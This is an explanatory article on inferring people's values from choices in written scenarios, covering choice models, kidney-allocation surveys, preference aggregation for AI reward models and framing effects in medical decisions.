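# Inferring what people value from written scenarios and stated choices

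## What does it mean to infer someone's values from choices in written scenarios?

Researchers study what people value by describing a decision in writing, asking people what they would choose, and fitting a statistical model to the answers. Health economists use this method to learn how patients weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks. Computer scientists use it to build AI systems whose decisions are meant to agree with human moral judgment. Some bioethicists hope to use it to predict what a patient who can no longer speak would have wanted.

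The allocation of donor kidneys gives a clear example, because there are never enough of them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, told several hundred survey participants that one kidney was available and asked which of two patients should have priority for it. This was one of their pairs:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
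| Dependent children | 2 | 4 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

The researchers deliberately made the pair hard, with four features favouring A and four favouring B. If a respondent picks B, her answer fits several explanations. She may care most about the fifteen years of life, or about the four children. She may think that a criminal record should not affect a medical decision, or she may count it against B but find that other things outweigh it. She may also have misread a row.

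Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about pairs of this kind for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain twenty. Two participants chose A for different reasons. One was thinking of the child who would otherwise lose a parent. The other thought the pros and cons cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list.

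A series of answers narrows down which values could explain a respondent's choices, because the researcher controls what changes from one pair to the next. If two patients differ only in their criminal record and the respondent picks the one without convictions, convictions matter to her. The researcher can then set two convictions against five extra years of life, then ten, then fifteen. The point at which the respondent switches shows roughly how many years it takes to offset the convictions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 pairs, of which nine differ in a single feature (age, drinking or number of dependents) and five force a trade-off between two or more features. However, no such series can show how much a respondent cares about a feature that the descriptions leave out.

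### The basic terms

A *scenario* is a written description of a decision and its options. An *attribute* is a feature on which the options differ, so the table above has eight. A *discrete choice experiment* is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes the researcher varies by design.

*Utility* is the number a choice model assigns to an option, with higher numbers for options people choose more often. In these models it does not mean happiness or welfare, as it sometimes does in philosophy and economics. The *weight* of an attribute is how much one more unit of it changes an option's utility. For example, one more year of life gained might slightly raise the utility of choosing a patient, while one more criminal conviction might lower it a lot. The most common model, the logit, converts the difference in utility between two options into the probability that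 a person chooses one over the other.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they would choose in a described situation. A *revealed preference* is one indicated by an actual choice with real consequences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues use "revealed" differently, to describe the importance of each attribute as estimated from survey choices. They contrast this with the importance that participants report when asked directly. By the economists' definition, both are stated preferences, because neither affected whether a patient received a kidney.

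### Predicting, measuring and justifying

A researcher who fits a choice model may want to predict what people will choose, to measure what they value, or to decide what ought to be done. These aims are easy to confuse, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

A model can predict people's choices accurately and still mismeasure what they value. In the early 1970s, before the new BART rail system opened, the economist Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed travellers in the San Francisco area and used a model of their travel choices to forecast how many would ride it. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's was 6.3 percent, and the true figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He later conceded in Access Magazine that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public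 transport and how many would keep using buses once the trains ran. Anyone who used the model to measure how much people mind walking would therefore have underestimated it.

The kidney studies raise a subtler version of the problem. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) described eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). They showed 289 people all 28 possible pairs and used the answers to estimate a score for each type of patient. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored about 0.24. Under their model, these scores imply that about 81 percent of people would choose the healthier patient.

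The scores can be used to predict choices, but they don't show that people think the first patient's life matters four times as much as the second's, and Freedman and colleagues warn against reading them this way. If every respondent thought the difference in health was slight but let it decide the matter because nothing else separated the patients, the choices would be nearly unanimous and the scores far apart. How often people choose one option over another reflects how widely and reliably they rank it higher, which is different from how much more they value it.

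The ranking turned out to be enough for Freedman and colleagues' purpose. They were studying kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm first maximizes the number of transplants, and they used the scores only to choose between solutions that tied for the most transplants. They hadn't asked anyone whether, say, two patients of one type should come before three of another, so they thought it wrong to let the scores decide such cases. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the simulated exchange matched each type of patient at almost the same rate as before.

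Whether an exchange *should* rank patients by such scores is a moral question that can't be settled with the model. In the simulations, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62 percent of patients of every type, while the version with the survey scores matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest. One argument for using people's judgments is that those affected by a decision should have a say in how it is made. But the 289 respondents were online workers, who may not represent the general public, let alone patients and donors, and they had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. People also have biases that they would reject on reflection. Freedman and colleagues therefore presented their work as a proof of concept and did not recommend the scores for real use.

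Moral judgment had already entered when the researchers chose the attributes. They asked 100 other people which features an allocation policy should and should not consider. Eighty named age as a feature it should consider, and ten named it as one it should not. Most found race unacceptable, and it never appeared in the scenarios, so respondents could not act on it. This precaution is sensible, but it means the scores describe people's choices within limits set by the researchers and an earlier group of respondents.

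Many of the twenty people Keswani and colleagues interviewed also confused how they themselves decide with the policy they would recommend. A person may favour the parent of young children in a particular case and still think that a hospital should not. If she answers some questions according to her own judgement and others according to the policy she would recommend, a model of her choices will blend the two.

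### Why researchers ask instead of observing

Researchers often can't avoid these difficulties by watching what people do, because many of the decisions that matter here can't be observed. Most people never allocate a kidney. In the United States, a national network designs the allocation policy, so a real allocation shows what the rules require, which may be quite different from what a doctor or a member of the public would prefer. It would also be unethical for a researcher to stage the choice by handing out organs based on survey answers. Patients who have lost the capacity to decide are a harder case still, because someone else must choose for them and no one can ever observe what they would have chosen at that moment.

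Other choices concern things that do not yet exist, such as a drug still in development. McFadden had this problem when he studied demand for BART before it opened, and he had to work from the trips people were already making. He wrote in Access Magazine that economists had since learned to forecast demand for innovative products much better by asking people what they would do in "well-structured hypothetical-choice settings".

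Written scenarios also let researchers separate attributes that are correlated in real life. Older patients usually have fewer years to gain from a transplant, so if real decisions favoured the young, it would be unclear whether the deciders cared about age itself or about years of life. In a written scenario, the researcher can describe a 70-year-old who stands to gain more years than a 40-year-old. However, respondents have nothing at stake in such a scenario, and may choose differently when they do.

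### Where the method came from

The idea that choices between pairs can yield a scale of value goes back to the psychology of perception. Psychologists had long asked people which of two weights felt heavier, and knew that the same person would give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, made this inconsistency the basis of a measuring method. If two specimens of handwriting are close in quality, an observer will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. If they are far apart, she will almost always prefer the same one. How often she prefers it therefore indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version of his law,

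S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of judgments in favour of the first. If the observer prefers the two equally often, x₁₂ is zero and they stand at the same point. If she prefers the first 84 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the first stands about 1.4 units higher. The unit is the amount by which the apparent quality of a single specimen fluctuates from one occasion to another.

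Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct", but it did not depend on physical weight or length, so it could also measure social attitudes. He gave it what he considered a severe test in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. He wrote that, ideally, a single observer would make several hundred judgments of each pair. Few people will do that, so researchers usually pool the answers of many people who each judge a pair once. Thurstone thought this was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. People are split in this way about who should get a kidney, and *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticizes earlier work for fitting a single utility function to people whose moral preferences conflict.

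In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler rule. Each item gets a positive score, and its chance of beating a rival is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Freedman and colleagues used this rule for their eight patients. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule, for choices among any number of options, from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

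Economists had until then paid little attention to choices of this kind. McFadden (2000) writes in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that before the 1960s, economists who applied theory to data used figures for whole markets and treated each market as one representative person. He drew on Thurstone, Luce and others to build models of individuals with different tastes who choose between separate alternatives, such as going by car or by bus. Meanwhile, market researchers were developing conjoint analysis, in which people ranked or rated descriptions of complete products and the researcher used their answers to work out how much they valued each feature. Jordan Louviere and others replaced the ratings with choices, because shoppers choose products and seldom rate them. Health economists then used these discrete choice experiments to study treatments and services.

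The method reached AI research largely through self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine study, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people all over the world decided whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and other researchers then trained models on their answers. The kidney studies followed the same plan on a smaller scale, and researchers now also use their data to test language models. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight models the 14 pairs described earlier, 60 times each. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice for the pair, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of the models' answers. Asking one model many times is therefore a poor way to find out how much people disagree. The comparison does not show that the models are more decisive than an individual would be, because repeated runs of one model naturally vary less than answers from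 many different people.

### The assumption behind the method

All of this work assumes that people have fairly stable preferences and that their answers express them. A person's answers can vary, as long as they vary around a centre that stays roughly the same between the day of the survey and the day someone uses the model. Thurstone expected judgments to fluctuate, and his method would fail if they never did.

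People might fail to meet this condition because they had no settled view about kidneys before the survey and made one up from whatever the description mentioned. Or they might have a view that changes as they think about it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that an AI system built on unstable answers may make decisions that do not match the respondents' values. Researchers can test the assumption by giving the same person the same pair a week later, changing the wording but not the facts, or waiting until someone faces the real decision and seeing what they do.

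## How do a few dozen choices become a numerical model of what people value?

Choice models keep Thurstone's idea that a person's judgments fluctuate around a stable centre, and they add a formula for where that centre lies. Each option has a utility with two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the attributes in the description. The second, the error term, covers everything else that affects the choice at that moment, such as a feature the researcher left out or a lapse of attention. For patient A,

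U(A) = V(A) + ε(A), where V(A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are A's attributes, such as years of life gained, and the w's are the respondent's weights. The respondent picks the patient with the higher total utility U. Economists call this a random utility model, though the name doesn't mean that people choose at random. The researcher can calculate V but can't observe ε, so they can give only a probability for each choice.

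### From utilities to probabilities

To calculate that probability, the researcher has to assume how the errors are distributed. Thurstone assumed a normal curve. In the logit model, the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The chance that an error falls below a number t is exp(−exp(−t)), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

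Suppose A's total utility comes out at t. B loses if its own utility is lower, which happens with probability exp(−exp(V(B) − t)). A's utility could have taken other values, so the researcher averages this probability over all of them, counting each according to how likely it is. The average comes to

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−D)], where D = V(A) − V(B).

The first version is the Bradley–Terry rule, with exp(V) as each patient's score. The second gives the S-shaped curve and depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Keswani and colleagues use a third form of the same model for their kidney survey, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals a weighted sum of the differences between the two patients.

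For example, a respondent might have weights of 0.15 for each year of life gained, 0.10 for each year on the waiting list and −0.40 for each daily drink. Compared with Patient B, Patient A would gain four more years of life, has waited four fewer years and had three more drinks a day.

| | A minus B | Weight | Contribution to A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | +4 | 0.15 | +0.6 |
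| Years on the waiting list | −4 | 0.10 | −0.4 |
| Drinks a day | +3 | −0.40 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | −1.0 |

With D at −1.0, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or 27 percent. The weights also show the respondent's trade-offs. One daily drink offsets 0.40 / 0.15, or about 2.7, years of life, or four years of waiting. The respondent would be evenly torn if A gained nearly seven more years of life than described.

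A weight's effect in percentage points depends on the other attributes, and is largest when they leave the choice close. One more year of life for A would raise the probability from 27 to 30 percent. If A had started far behind, with D at −4, the same extra year would raise it from 1.8 to 2.1 percent.

### Finding the weights

The researcher works back from people's answers to the weights, usually by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the weights under which those answers would have been most probable.

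Suppose a respondent sees ten pairs of people who differ only by one daily drink, and she picks the lighter drinker six times. If drinking had no weight, each answer would be a coin toss, and the probability of her exact series of answers would be 0.00098. With a weight of −1.0, it would be 0.00080. The probability is highest, at 0.00119, with a weight of about −0.41, which gives the lighter drinker a 60 percent chance of being picked, matching her six picks in ten.

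Ten answers are therefore too few to estimate the weight well, since a weight of zero fits them almost as well as the best weight. If she gave a hundred answers split in the same proportion, a weight of zero would make them only 13 percent as probable as the best weight.

With several attributes, a computer searches for all the weights at once, adjusting them step by step to make the answers more probable. McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the logarithm of the logit model's likelihood is strictly concave, so it has at most one peak and the computer can't get stuck on a lower one. He had written a program for this search in 1965, after Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked him how to analyse her data on highway route choices.

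A few dozen choices are enough because a logit model that uses a weighted sum needs only one weight per attribute. Keswani and colleagues gave each participant 60 pairs of patients per session, and for most pairs they drew each patient's eight attributes independently and at random. Without the weighted sum, a researcher would need a separate score for every kind of patient, and even with only two values per attribute there would be 256 kinds and 32,640 possible pairs. The weighted sum assumes that a daily drink counts equally against a parent of four and a person without children, but some people don't decide this way.

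When a respondent's answers are perfectly consistent, no weight fits them best. If she had picked the lighter drinker all ten times, a weight of −5 would fit her answers better than −2, and −10 better still. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty for large scores, which guarantees a single estimate. The size of that estimate then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

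### Strong preferences or consistent answers?

Doubling all three weights in the worked example, to 0.30, 0.20 and −0.80, still leaves one drink offsetting 2.7 years of life. But A's disadvantage doubles to −2.0, and the chance of choosing A falls from 27 to 12 percent. Halving the original weights would raise that chance to 38 percent.

A respondent with the doubled weights might care twice as much about everything, or she might have the same values as the first respondent and be less affected by whatever is in the error term. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no number of answers to such pairs can distinguish them.

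Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains the problem using a scale parameter, μ, that multiplies every weight. A large μ means small errors. The variance of each error is π²/(6μ²), according to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, so doubling μ cuts the variance to a quarter. As μ approaches zero, the options become equally likely to be chosen, whatever the respondent's weights. As μ grows without limit, the respondent always picks the option with the higher V. The data reveal only the product of μ and each weight, so researchers usually set μ to 1. Bierlaire warns that the parameter still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a new setting.

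So a weight of −0.8 for one person and −0.4 for another doesn't show that the first minds drinking twice as much. Ratios of weights can be compared between people, because μ cancels when one weight is divided by another. Economists often divide by the weight of cost to calculate willingness to pay, as in the formula in NYU Stern's *Multinomial Choice Models*. In the kidney example, the natural divisor is the weight of a year of life. Both respondents would trade 2.7 years of life against one drink, and two-thirds of a year against one year of waiting. The ratio is useless for someone who gives years of life almost no weight, because the divisor is then close to zero.

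A respondent can also have a low scale without being careless. If she always favours the parent, but the model doesn't include whether someone has dependents, her choices will look erratic and the model's weights will come out small, even though she follows a strict rule.

Some health researchers estimate scale explicitly. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a survey in eight European countries, used a model with a separate scale parameter for each respondent, which analysts often interpret as how consistently that person answered. But *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review in which most published analyses of differences between respondents did not account for scale. Some of the disagreements about values in that literature may therefore be differences in how consistently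 people answered.

### One set of scores for everyone

The simplest way to model a group is to pool everyone's answers and fit a model to them as if they all came from one respondent. Freedman and colleagues did this in their kidney exchange study.

To choose the attributes, the researchers asked each of the 100 people in their preliminary survey to list four features that should count and four that should not, and two researchers sorted the answers into categories. After age, the most popular were health problems that people see as under a patient's control, such as those due to diet or drinking (53 in favour, 5 against), and general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 in favour, 9 against). Dependents came fourth with much less support (18 in favour, 5 against), so the researchers used only the top three attributes.

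An open question like this records what comes to mind, which may not be everything a person would endorse. Only nine people wrote that a criminal record should count, and Freedman and colleagues note that more might have agreed if asked directly. They had also given age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised the number of people who mentioned it.

The 289 respondents in the main survey then each judged all 28 pairs of the eight patients, in random order. Half of them saw each pair with the patients' positions swapped, to cancel out any tendency to pick the one at the top of the screen. The researchers used the resulting 8,092 answers to fit one Bradley–Terry score per type of patient.

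| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No major problem | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No major problem | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No major problem | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
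| 70 | Heavy | No major problem | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores also allow a rough check on the weighted sum, because the logarithm of each score is a utility. Skin cancer lowers a patient's utility by between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the patient's age and drinking. Heavy drinking lowers it by 1.8 to 2.3, and being 70 by 2.2 to 2.7. Each attribute lowers utility by roughly the same amount whatever the patient's other attributes, so a weighted sum describes the pooled answers fairly well, though it may describe individual respondents badly.

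The scores then went into the program that matches the exchange's pairs of patients and donors. It looks for cycles, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Cycles are usually limited to two to four pairs because surgeons must do all the transplants at once in case a donor backs out.

Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one of the type B patients must go without a transplant. The ordinary program ranks the two type B patients equally. To break such ties, Freedman and colleagues ran the program a second time to find the matching with the highest total score among those with the most transplants.

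The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each program. The scores, which only broke ties, barely changed how many patients the exchange matched. The ties mostly involved pairs that are hard to match, meaning those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. These patients' chances of a match rose or fell substantially with their scores, while other patients did about equally well under either program.

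### When people disagree

A single set of scores can hide disagreement. Suppose half of the respondents count heavy drinking against a patient, with a weight of −0.8 per daily drink. The other half see alcoholism as an illness that gives a patient an extra claim to help, with a weight of +0.8. If two patients differ only by one daily drink, the first group picks the lighter drinker 69 percent of the time and the second group 31 percent of the time. Together they split evenly, so the pooled weight is zero, the same as if nobody cared about drinking.

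An analysis can distinguish these two groups from people tossing coins only if each person answers more than once. If everyone were asked about two pairs in which the patients differ by five drinks, about 48 percent would choose the lighter drinker both times and another 48 percent would choose the heavier drinker both times. Among people tossing coins, half would choose the lighter drinker once and the heavier drinker once.

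Several models use this information. One of them, the *mixed logit*, lets the weights vary from person to person and assumes that they follow some distribution, usually a normal curve. The researcher estimates the centre and spread of that distribution instead of one fixed set of weights. No simple formula gives the resulting probabilities, so a computer draws many sets of weights from the distribution, calculates the probability of a respondent's whole series of answers under each set, and averages the results.

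*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* fits a model of this kind to the same 8,092 answers. Whenever a new pair entered the simulated exchange, the program drew a new set of weights from the estimated distribution and used it to rank the patients who could receive a kidney from the pair's donor. The weights did not represent the donor's own views. Because they were drawn at random to reflect the range of moral views in the survey, a minority view sometimes decided who got a kidney.

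The study compared the programs by how highly the drawn weights ranked each matched patient among the eight types, with 1 the best. The median result was 3.24 for the new program, 3.66 for the program with a single set of scores and 4.06 for the one that treated all patients equally. The new program had a built-in advantage because it was designed to do well on the same rankings that the test used. The result shows that an exchange can act on varied preferences without matching fewer patients, but it is weaker evidence that the respondents would be happier with the outcome.

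A normal curve also has a single peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. For the two groups above, a curve with the right centre and spread would place more than a third of people within 0.4 of zero, where there is nobody. A *latent-class model* suits this case better. It assumes the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and size of each group together. It also gives the probability that a respondent belongs to each group. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, and small samples make the estimates imprecise. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A* had only 57 respondents, while most such studies have more than 300, so its standard errors were large.

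A third approach, the *Bayesian hierarchical model*, estimates weights for every individual but uses everyone else's answers as a starting point. Suppose one respondent's own answers suggest a weight of −1.0 per drink, with a margin of uncertainty of 0.3, while weights in the population centre on −0.4 and typically vary by 0.3. Her answers and the population are equally informative, so the model estimates her weight as halfway between them, at −0.7. If she answered four times as many questions and they pointed to the same weight, her margin would halve and the estimate would move to about −0.88. This approach prevents wild estimates from a handful of answers, but it also means that the weights estimated for someone who answered very few questions mostly reflect other people's answers.

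Scale is a problem for all of these models. Two latent classes may have the same values and differ only in how consistently their members answer, and the hemophilia study did not try to separate differences in values from differences in consistency. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* warns that a model that ignores variation in consistency between people mixes it up with their preferences, and that the resulting bias can be very large.

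### What a single score rewards

People who build AI systems often want one score per option even when they know that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the answers of people with differing preferences produces scores that rank the options by their *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a model free to give each option whatever score fits best.

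The shares in Freedman and colleagues' table are Borda counts in this sense, because every respondent judged every pair. As the theorem predicts, the shares rank the eight patients in the same order as the scores do.

Ranking by Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 respondents rank patient A first, then B, then C, and the other 40 rank B first, then C, then A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A's average share is 60 percent. B gets 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, an average of 70 percent. B therefore gets the highest score, although most respondents would give the kidney to A over B. If the researcher had left out C, A would have come first. The choice of which patients to include can thus change the order of two patients even when no respondent's preference between them changes.

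Respondents could also exploit the rule. If the 60 who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50, leaving A the highest at 60. Few people would think to do this in an anonymous survey, but people might if they knew their answers would determine a real policy.

The same result applies to chatbots. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a *reward model* to score responses, usually with the paired-comparison formula above. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that does this for a college admissions assistant. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant annoys 80 percent of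 customers, who lose one unit of utility each, and helps the other 20 percent, who gain ten units each because they learn how to pay for college. A response that mentions the grant would raise average utility by 1.2 units but lose four out of five comparisons.

Ranking options by average utility can give a few people with extreme preferences a great deal of influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model recovers this ranking when utilities vary between people in the same way for every option, but they also prove that no method relying only on comparisons can recover it in every case, even with unlimited data. For example, a low-income student who needs the grant and a wealthy one who finds it slightly boring each contribute one answer, and neither answer shows how much is at stake for that student.

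## How much does the wording of the question decide the answer?

Researchers use choice models to infer what people value from their answers. Those answers also depend on how the question is worded, so two researchers who describe the same decision differently can infer different values for the same people.

### Designing the scenarios

To design a discrete choice experiment, a researcher first needs a list of attributes, and usually gets it by asking people who know the decision first-hand. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes a study of prostate cancer treatments in which Sculpher and colleagues interviewed 14 patients and drew eight attributes from the interviews, including hot flushes, energy level, sex drive, life expectancy and out-of-pocket cost. They then offered 180 men a longer interview based on these attributes, and 129 completed it.

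Researchers tend to keep the list of features short. The kidney survey in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) used only a few easily measured features, so that working out each participant's preferences would not take many questions.

The researcher also has to choose the levels, the values each attribute can take. In the 14 pairs Dickerson and colleagues used, for example, patients were 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old and had up to two drinks a day. The range of levels affects how important an attribute looks. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, being 70 instead of 30 lowered a patient's utility by 2.2 to 2.7, slightly more than heavy drinking did. If the two ages had been 30 and 40, and each year of age counted equally, the effect would have been about 0.6, and drinking would have seemed to matter far more than age.

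The patients' attributes must vary independently. Suppose that in every pair one patient is ten years older and also has one more drink a day. The answers would reveal only ten times the weight of a year of age plus the weight of a daily drink. A respondent who minds drinking and ignores age could look the same as one who minds age and ignores drinking, however many questions they answered. Researchers avoid this by drawing each attribute at random or by picking a balanced set from all combinations. Either method can produce odd patients, such as a 90-year-old with two young children, whom respondents may not take seriously.

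Many surveys offer an opt-out, such as no treatment or a coin flip between two patients. Without one, the answers show which option people prefer when they must choose, but not whether they find either acceptable.

Finally, the researcher can fix all the questions in advance or let a program choose each one based on the answers so far. Suppose a respondent's answers leave open whether one daily drink offsets two years of life for her or six. Asking her to weigh one drink against one year would not help, because she would favour the lighter drinker either way. Asking her to weigh one drink against four years would separate the two possibilities. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) use a program that keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, asks the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most, and updates the probabilities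 after each answer.

Chen and colleagues first tried the program on simulated respondents whose weights they knew. The estimates improved more slowly after about 20 questions and levelled off at around 40, so they asked real participants 20. Working out the best next question took too long to do while participants waited, so they prepared sequences beforehand and accepted a small loss of accuracy. They suggest studying whether the choice of questions affects the preferences the program infers.

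### Facts that respondents fill in

When a scenario leaves out something that respondents care about, they may guess it from the details they are given. Suppose a respondent cares only about the years of life that a patient would gain, with a weight of 0.15 per year. The survey gives the patients' ages but not the years they would gain, and she assumes that a patient who is 40 years older would gain 12 fewer. She will then pick the younger patient 86 percent of the time, and a model fitted to her choices will wrongly indicate that she cares about age itself. If a hospital used that model in a case where the older patient would gain more years, the hospital could choose the wrong patient by her standards.

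*How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on kidney allocation. The experiment compared the effect of information that can be checked, such as a patient's demographics or blood test results, with that of a prediction, such as the probability that the transplant will succeed. Adding a prediction significantly changed how people used the other facts. One likely reason is that people no longer had to infer the chances of success from those facts. The prediction may also have drawn attention away from them.

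People also weighed a predicted probability of success differently depending on whether they believed an AI system or human doctors had made the prediction. A single weight for probability of success misses this difference, so a model fitted to answers about doctors' predictions may not hold once a hospital starts getting its predictions from software.

Knowledge of earlier decisions can also affect respondents' choices. Chen and colleagues asked 33 online workers to imagine a deadly epidemic with one effective cure in short supply. The respondents compared plans that gave the cure to one group at a time: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public health advice, military personnel or essential workers. For each plan, they saw how many members of each group would receive the cure, die or remain at risk.

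The fitted model gives each group a weight and a ceiling. Curing more members of a group raises a plan's utility only until the cured share reaches the ceiling. For example, suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a ceiling of 40 percent, and the elderly have a weight of 2 and a ceiling of 80 percent. Caregivers come first until 40 percent of them have had the cure, and then the elderly come first.

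On average, respondents favoured caregivers most while few people had received the cure. As more people received it, respondents gave more weight to the elderly and people who had followed public health advice. Military personnel began slightly ahead of essential workers and the medically vulnerable but soon fell to last place.

This is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues had too few respondents to establish statistical significance, and they inferred the shift from the fitted model instead of randomly assigning people different histories and comparing their choices. The model also allowed concern for a group to stop at a ceiling but never to grow, so some of the levelling off was built in. However, the reasons respondents wrote down generally matched the priorities the model inferred for them. Chen and colleagues also point to a real case at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where staff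 couldn't evacuate everyone from the storm-damaged hospital. Over several days, the staff switched from prioritising the most vulnerable patients to prioritising those most likely to benefit. A survey that presents each pair of kidney patients without mentioning earlier allocations would miss changes like this.

### Survival or mortality?

People may choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky showed this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 would live, and others read how many would die.

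| Out of 100 patients | Survival version | Mortality version |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery: during or just after treatment | 90 live | 10 die |
| Surgery: by the end of one year | 68 alive | 32 dead |
| Surgery: by the end of five years | 34 alive | 66 dead |
| Radiation: during treatment | 100 live | 0 die |
| Radiation: by the end of one year | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| Radiation: by the end of five years | 22 alive | 78 dead |

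*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18 percent of those who read the survival version chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the mortality version. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students who knew statistics than among patients. Random changes of answer would affect readers of both versions alike, so they couldn't produce such a gap.

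Tversky and Kahneman argue that the wording matters because radiation's initial advantage over surgery seems larger when described as a cut in the risk of death from 10 percent to zero than as a rise in survival from 90 to 100 percent. Others report a smaller gap for the whole study, with 75 percent choosing surgery in the survival version and 58 percent in the mortality version. This may be because Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover about half of the 1,153 respondents.

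McNeil and her co-authors also found that surgery was more popular when they named the treatments than when they left them unidentified, presumably because respondents used their existing beliefs about surgery to fill in what the numbers left out. Surgery was also more popular when respondents saw each treatment's life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at each stage. A life expectancy is a single average, so it doesn't show the risk of dying during surgery.

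The experiment on choosing between surgery and radiation is usually taken to show that people's preferences depend on whether they think about living or dying. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected instead that many people had misread the mortality version. The 32 deaths in the first year after surgery include the 10 during treatment, but someone who adds the figures together counts 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes radiation look like the better treatment.

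Macchi and Zulato gave half of 180 students at an Italian university the original wording. Of these, 64 percent of those who read the survival version chose surgery, compared with 22 percent of those who read the mortality version. The other half read a revised wording, which said that "22 more" would die within the first year and "34 more" by the fifth. With this wording, 73 percent chose surgery in the survival version and 71 percent in the mortality version, so the difference almost disappeared.

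Much of the most famous framing effect in medicine may therefore come from readers adding the figures incorrectly. Macchi and Zulato's results don't rule out a real framing effect, though. They call misreading only one possible interpretation, and two earlier studies that also reported the deaths in each period separately had conflicting results on whether the effect remained. Misreading would be a serious problem for anyone measuring what patients value, but clearer writing can fix it.

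### Two ways to value a health state

Patients may have to choose between a treatment that prolongs life and one that improves it. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx, for which radiation offers a lower chance of survival than surgery but preserves speech. The researchers estimated that about 20 percent of participants would choose radiation to keep their voices.

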